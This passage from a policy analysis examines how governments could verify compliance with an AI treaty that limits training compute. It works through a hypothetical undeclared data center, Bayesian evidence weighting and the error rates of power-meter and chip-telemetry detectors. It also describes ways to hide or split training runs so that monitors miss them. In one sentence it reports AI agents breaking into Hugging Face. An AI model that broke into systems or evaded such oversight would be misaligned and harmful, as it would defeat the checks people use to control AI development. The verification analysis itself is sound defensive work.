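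Analysts should also look at unresolved concerns together. If there are five independent concerns about a state, each with a 30 percent chance of being a real violation, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent, although no single case would justify a charge. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter states from combining several ambiguous violations into a significant one. But if all five concerns came from the same faulty sensor, they could all be false alarms, so a penalty based on their number alone would be unfair.

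**Analysts should state confidence separately from likelihood.** Data from new monitoring devices might indicate an 80 percent chance of a banned run before anyone had tested the devices against a determined cheater. Analysts should then call a banned run "likely" or "very likely", but say that they have low confidence in that judgment. Exercises in which testers try to evade the devices would show how often they miss a violation, and trials on permitted work would show how often they raise a false alarm. Both could raise confidence without changing the estimate.

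**Findings should record dissent.** Government experts had objected when the United States misread Soviet nuclear tests and Iraq's aluminum tubes. Similar disputes are likely over AI, for example about whether a pattern of power use came from training or from serving customers. Few people are also able to check some kinds of finding. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Other governments could learn from a published dissent which technical question to ask their own experts.

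A government could publish a reasoned summary of its finding that gives the rule at issue, the estimated size of the training run with its range of error, the types of evidence, and the innocent explanations it considered. None of this requires releasing a company's code. The summary would give the accused state something specific to answer, which the 2024 US charge over chloropicrin did not.

### What transfers badly

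Annual reports would be too slow for an AI agreement. A training run that began in January 2027 would appear in a report due in April 2028, 15 months later. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, a rival could by then match the resulting model with about a quarter of the computation. An AI agreement would need findings triggered by suspicious events, much like the 15-day notices that Congress once required on Russian missiles.

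Governments may also need quick precautions, such as turning off chips during an investigation, which would be expensive but reversible. If a needless pause did a quarter as much harm as letting a real violation continue, the threshold formula would justify a pause when the probability of a violation was above 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20 percent.

Evidence of AI training can disappear quickly. Scientists solved the Sverdlovsk anthrax case partly with tissue samples that Russian doctors had kept for 13 years, but a company can delete a training log in seconds. The records may also include people's medical data or government secrets, so Baker and colleagues consider keeping some data for only a few days, even though they estimate that storing usage data would add 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a model.

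Digital fingerprints, or *hashes*, offer a partial solution. The company gives inspectors a short code for each piece of data, and the inspectors pick some codes at random without seeing the data. The company then keeps only the matching pieces for later checks, when inspectors can compare codes to see whether anyone changed the data.

Even complete records may not settle what a computer did. Inspectors could run the same model again on the same inputs and compare the answers, but an honest company could fail this check. Computers round off after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Baker and colleagues conclude that operators can remove this problem by recording the random choices, keeping inputs in the same groups, and using whole-number arithmetic. Unless an agreement required these measures in advance, inspectors would find it harder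 to tell cheating from rounding differences.

The existence of a data center proves little, because the same chips can train a banned model one month and serve civilian customers the next. Two things limit this problem. A limit on computation applies whatever the purpose, so inspectors would need to distinguish training from other work but would not need to judge why a company was training a model. Advanced AI chips also have fewer unrelated uses than the equipment in a biology laboratory.

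Private companies, not governments, do much of the most advanced AI work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement whose Article I bars governments from permitting others in their jurisdiction to work toward superintelligence. A compliance finding would then have to cover whether the government knew about the work, or should have stopped it. The International Court of Justice made a similar distinction when it found that Serbia had failed to prevent a genocide but had not committed one.

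Rented chips make it harder to decide which government is responsible. A Chinese company might train a model remotely on an American company's chips in a third country, and the treaty would have to specify which of the three governments must report the training run. AI agents also complicate the question of responsibility. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Even if everyone agreed on what the agents did, they would still have to decide whether the United States had broken a promise.

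Analysts also have no record of confirmed AI treaty violations to estimate a base rate from, so two honest teams could start from very different priors. They could at least publish the range of priors they tried. Exercises with simulated cheaters would not help them estimate how often states cheat, because such exercises only test how well the sensors work.

A state that is complying with an AI agreement can still have a good reason to keep inspectors out, which is to protect trade secrets. The code and data that could show that a company is complying are also what its competitors would most like to steal. Refusing to share them is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless inspectors offer a safe way to check. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides secure and trust, where software could test sensitive data without showing it to the inspectors.

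### National findings or a joint technical body

The strongest argument for national findings is that the accused state cannot block them. On a two-member council, either China or the United States could veto a finding against itself. A national government can also act quickly and use secret sources that it would never share with a body that includes the accused state. For an undeclared data center, its intelligence may be the only evidence.

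National agencies have trouble telling what a data center's chips are doing. Satellites can photograph the building, and the building's power supply suggests how many chips it holds, but the same chips could be training a banned model or running an old one. An international team with access to the chips could tell the difference more reliably, and could also reassure countries that trust neither the United States nor China. The joint US-Soviet nuclear tests of 1988 are a good precedent, because shared measurements settled a question about Soviet compliance after years of US accusations.

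On balance, the past cases support separating technical fact-finding from the judgment of whether a violation occurred. A joint technical body would measure training runs, inspect declared sites, and publish its results with error ranges and any dissent. Each government would then decide whether the facts amounted to a violation and explain its reasoning. This is an inference from how chemical and nuclear inspectors work, and no AI agreement has tested it.

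The arrangement would work only if the technical staff could publish their measurements without a vote. Otherwise, a government could suppress the facts behind an accusation even if it could not veto the accusation itself. A joint body would have to handle intelligence on undeclared sites separately, because relying on tips from one rival would invite the objection that Iran raised about Israeli documents. It could use such tips to choose where to inspect, but base its published findings only on what its own staff had checked.

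## A worked finding on a limit to AI training

In this hypothetical case, Countries A and B belong to a treaty that bans undeclared training runs above 10^26 operations. In June 2027, analysts in Country A find a data center in Country B that B has never mentioned. It draws about 100 megawatts and seems to have run at full power for the past 90 days. Country A has to decide whether B broke the treaty and what to do about it.

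The limit is realistic. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals whose outright bans start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

This treaty limits training runs, so an undeclared data center does not break it. Country A has to show that a run above the limit took place.

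### How much training the site could do

Suppose the site uses Nvidia's H100 chip. The estimate takes three steps:

1. 100 megawatts / 1.4 kilowatts per chip = about 71,000 chips.
2. 71,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second = about 2.8 × 10^19 operations per second.
3. 2.8 × 10^19 × 7.8 million seconds (90 days) = about 2.2 × 10^26 operations.

The site could therefore have done 2.2 times as much training as the limit allows, but each input needs checking.

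**Power per chip.** An H100 uses 0.7 kilowatts, not counting servers, networks and cooling. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that 100,000 H100s, with servers and network equipment, need about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Scher and Thiergart give about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

Neither figure clearly includes cooling. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, multiplies server power by 1.14 for other computing equipment, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other building loads. Applied to 1.3 kilowatts, these multipliers give 1.8 to 2.1 kilowatts per chip. If the 100 megawatts covers the whole site, 1.4 kilowatts is probably too low. At 2.1 kilowatts, the site would hold about 48,000 chips and could do 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

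**Useful speed.** The H100's top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second is for 8-bit numbers, so the estimate assumes that the chip runs at 20 percent of that speed. This equals 40 percent of its top speed with 16-bit numbers, which is half as high. Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, so the true speed could be higher.

Breakdowns would instead lower the total. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 71,000 chips would stop about every 43 minutes. Losing ten minutes each time would cut the total to about 1.7 × 10^26.

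**Chip type.** Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts, and projects that it will have the equivalent of 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. With the computing power per megawatt projected for 2028, Country B's site could do about 7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

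**Total power.** Analysts can estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units in satellite images. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for the building's size.

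### When the total falls below the limit

A single wrong input would have to be off by a factor of about 2.2 to bring the total below 10^26. For example, the site would have to draw less than 45 megawatts or run for only 40 days. Several smaller errors in the same direction could together have the same effect.

| Case | Power | Kilowatts per chip | Useful operations per second per chip | Days | Total operations |
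|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 100 MW | 1.4 | 4 × 10^14 | 90 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Faster 8-bit training | 100 MW | 1.4 | 8 × 10^14 | 90 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Higher power per chip | 100 MW | 2.0 | 4 × 10^14 | 90 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Power overestimated by a factor of 1.4 | 71 MW | 1.4 | 4 × 10^14 | 90 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Shorter run | 100 MW | 1.4 | 4 × 10^14 | 40 | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| Three modest errors together | 71 MW | 2.0 | 3 × 10^14 | 90 | 8.3 × 10^25 |

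The site was therefore probably large enough for a banned run, though not by a wide margin. The estimate also limits the size of any breach, since reaching 10^27 operations with H100s would have taken more than a year at the original speed.

### Why capacity does not prove a training run

The chips might have processed customers' queries for the 90 days, or they might have trained five separate models with 4 × 10^25 operations each. The runs would total 2 × 10^26 operations, but each would be lawful. If the largest job used less than 45 percent of the site's capacity, it would also have stayed below the limit.

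The site might not be an AI data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that some US cryptocurrency mines can draw up to 500 megawatts and that smelters also use power around the clock.

It may also be unclear who used the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these systems remotely, so a system's location does not necessarily show who is using it. If a company from a third country rented the site, Country A would need to know whether the treaty made B responsible.

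Overhead images are much better evidence when a rule limits something visible, such as gas turbines, than when it limits computing operations, which can't be counted from the air. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how aerial photographs of an xAI data center in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the company's permits covered 15.

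### Updating on three pieces of evidence

In this example, Country A's analysts assess the claim that someone at the site used more than 10^26 operations in one connected training effort, which Country B did not declare. They start by giving the claim a 5 percent probability, then receive three pieces of evidence. All the probabilities and ratios are invented.

- **Images and power.** Analysts would find such a site in 80 percent of cases where the claim was true and 20 percent where it was false, a likelihood ratio of 4.
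- **An insider's account.** An employee says that the site trained one very large model. Such an account would appear in 50 percent of true cases and 5 percent of false ones, a ratio of 10.
- **Refused access.** Country A asks informally to visit, and B refuses, citing trade secrets. B would refuse in 90 percent of true cases and 30 percent of false ones, a ratio of 3.

Multiplying the odds by each ratio in turn gives these results:

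| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability | Directive 203 term | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% | At the boundary of the two lowest terms | None |
| Images and power | 4 to 19 | 17% | Very unlikely | None; ask B what the site is for |
| Insider's account added | 40 to 19 | 68% | Likely | Compliance concern |
| Refused access added | 120 to 19 | 86% | Very likely | Compliance concern |

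The grade changes when the insider comes forward because the insider's account is the first evidence about what the chips were doing. The refusal raises the probability that a violation occurred, but it doesn't give Country A the technical or legal facts it needs to determine that one did.

### If the insider had seen the images

If newspapers had published the satellite images before the employee came forward, someone who was mistaken or lying could have built a convincing story around them. If that happened in 20 percent of false cases instead of 5 percent, the insider's likelihood ratio would fall to 0.50 / 0.20, or 2.5.

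| How far the account depends on the images | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the account | Probability after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 68% | 86% |
| Partly dependent | 2.5 | 34% | 61% |
| Adds nothing to the images | 1 | 17% | 39% |

If the account is partly dependent, the final probability is "likely" instead of "very likely". Country A could still call the case a compliance concern, but it would have much weaker grounds for a public charge.

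Analysts may not know whether the employee had seen the images. If they thought both possibilities equally likely, they would expect a false story in 12.5 percent of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio would then be 4 and the final probability 72 percent. They should report that figure, rather than report 86 percent and mention the possible dependence only in a footnote.

### The draft finding

Suppose Country A establishes that the employee had not seen the images, so the probability stays at 86 percent. It could write:

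> Country A assesses that operators at the site very likely used more than 10^26 operations in an undeclared training effort between March and June 2027. We have low confidence in this judgment because it relies heavily on one insider, and we have no training logs, chip inventory or meter readings. We have not determined whether the treaty counts this effort as a single training run, so we regard the case as a compliance concern and request an inspection.

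The first sentence gives the likelihood, the second the confidence level and the missing evidence, and the third the legal doubt and the grade.

The 86 percent is only the probability that the factual claims are true. If Country A's lawyers saw an 80 percent chance that the treaty covered those facts, the probability of a violation would be 0.86 × 0.80, or about 69 percent.

### An inspection before a charge

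Suppose Country A's charging threshold is 90 percent, because a false charge would do nine times as much harm as staying silent about a real violation. Even if the legal question were settled, 86 percent confidence would be too low to accuse B. The expected harm from accusing B would be 0.14 × 9, or 1.26 units, compared with 0.86 for staying silent.

The threshold for formally requesting an inspection is lower. If a needless inspection did half as much harm as failing to inspect a real violation, the threshold would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 33 percent. Country A could therefore request an inspection at 86 percent, or at the 61 percent it would reach if the insider were partly dependent. At 17 percent, it should only ask B to explain the site.

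An inspection could confirm the finding more easily than refute it. Suppose inspectors would have a 70 percent chance of discovering matching logs or saved copies of the model if the finding were true, and a 5 percent chance if it were false. Discovering either would raise the probability that the finding is true from 86 to about 99 percent. Discovering neither would lower it only to about 67 percent, because B could have deleted the records.

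### Error rates in current research

The likelihood ratios above are invented because researchers have measured error rates for only some of these sources, and seldom in conditions like those Country A would face.

Satellite images can reveal large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues recommend combining images with inspections of suspect sites. However, even a perfect classifier could not detect banned training runs inside the data centers it found.

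Power meter readings can help show whether chips are training AI. Large training runs switch about once a second between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication between chips, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false alarm rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 96.

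Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method on five-minute readings, hiding training in up to 73 percent of them. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 percent of those runs, with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate. In small training experiments, hiding also took 93 to 267 percent more computation to get an equally good model. But the tests used simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector.

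A likelihood ratio of 96 applies to whether training took place, not to whether it exceeded 10^26 operations. If half of the innocent sites were running smaller, lawful training jobs that the meter detected just as well, the meter would raise an alarm at about 48 percent of innocent sites. The likelihood ratio for a banned run would then fall to about 2.

Rahman and Tajdari tested software that reads power, temperature and other basic measurements from the chips themselves. Across 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, it recognized 98.9 percent of training runs and mistook 3.06 percent of other runs for training, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32. When operators disguised the training in ways the software had not seen, its accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The method also requires chips that send readings their owner cannot alter.

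False alarms add up at a large site. If all 71,000 chips were serving customers and the software checked each one separately, it would wrongly flag about 2,200 of them at a 3.06 percent false alarm rate.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a detector that first separates AI from other work, then separates training from *inference* (running a finished model). The designers set its threshold to produce no false alarms on the innocent recordings they used. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero, since even 930 innocent recordings without a false alarm would be compatible with a rate of about 0.3 percent.

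Insider reports and refusals have no comparable error rates. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers and suggests lie detectors as an extra check. It also warns that secret AI research may be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only chips and data centers leave much physical trace. Country A may therefore depend most on insiders when it has the fewest ways to check their claims.

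### How the exercise can go wrong

The most obvious mistake is to treat 86 percent as a measurement, when it depends on the analysts' assumptions. If they had started with a probability of 7 percent instead of 5, they would have reached 90 percent, the charging threshold. With the original 5 percent, halving all three likelihood ratios would give 44 percent, and doubling them would give 98 percent. Country A should report a range and identify which assumptions affect it most.

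Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. In this example, the power estimate comes from cooling equipment in the satellite images, so the estimate and the images share one likelihood ratio. Repeated meter readings raise the same problem. If a machine with a similar rhythm causes one false detection, it will probably cause more, so analysts cannot multiply by 96 for every five-minute reading.

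A refusal to admit inspectors falls well short of proof, though it is easily mistaken for it. Even with a likelihood ratio of 3, B's refusal on its own would raise the probability of a violation only from 5 to about 14 percent. The ratio might be just 1.1 if innocent governments were nearly as likely as guilty ones to refuse, in order to protect trade secrets. The final probability, based on all the evidence, would then be about 70 percent, barely higher than before the refusal.

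The treaty may also fail to define a single training run. A 90-day run that broke down every 43 minutes would restart about 3,000 times. If each restart counted as a new run, almost no training would exceed the limit. A developer could also split the work among several cloud companies, a tactic that Rahman and Tajdari call *compute structuring*.

The treaty could instead count all the operations used to produce one model, across every restart and site. It would still need a rule for models built from older ones, since counting all the earlier work could push even a small update over the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes one possible solution, Scher and colleagues' proposal for a separate limit of 10^23 operations for work on a model after its main training.
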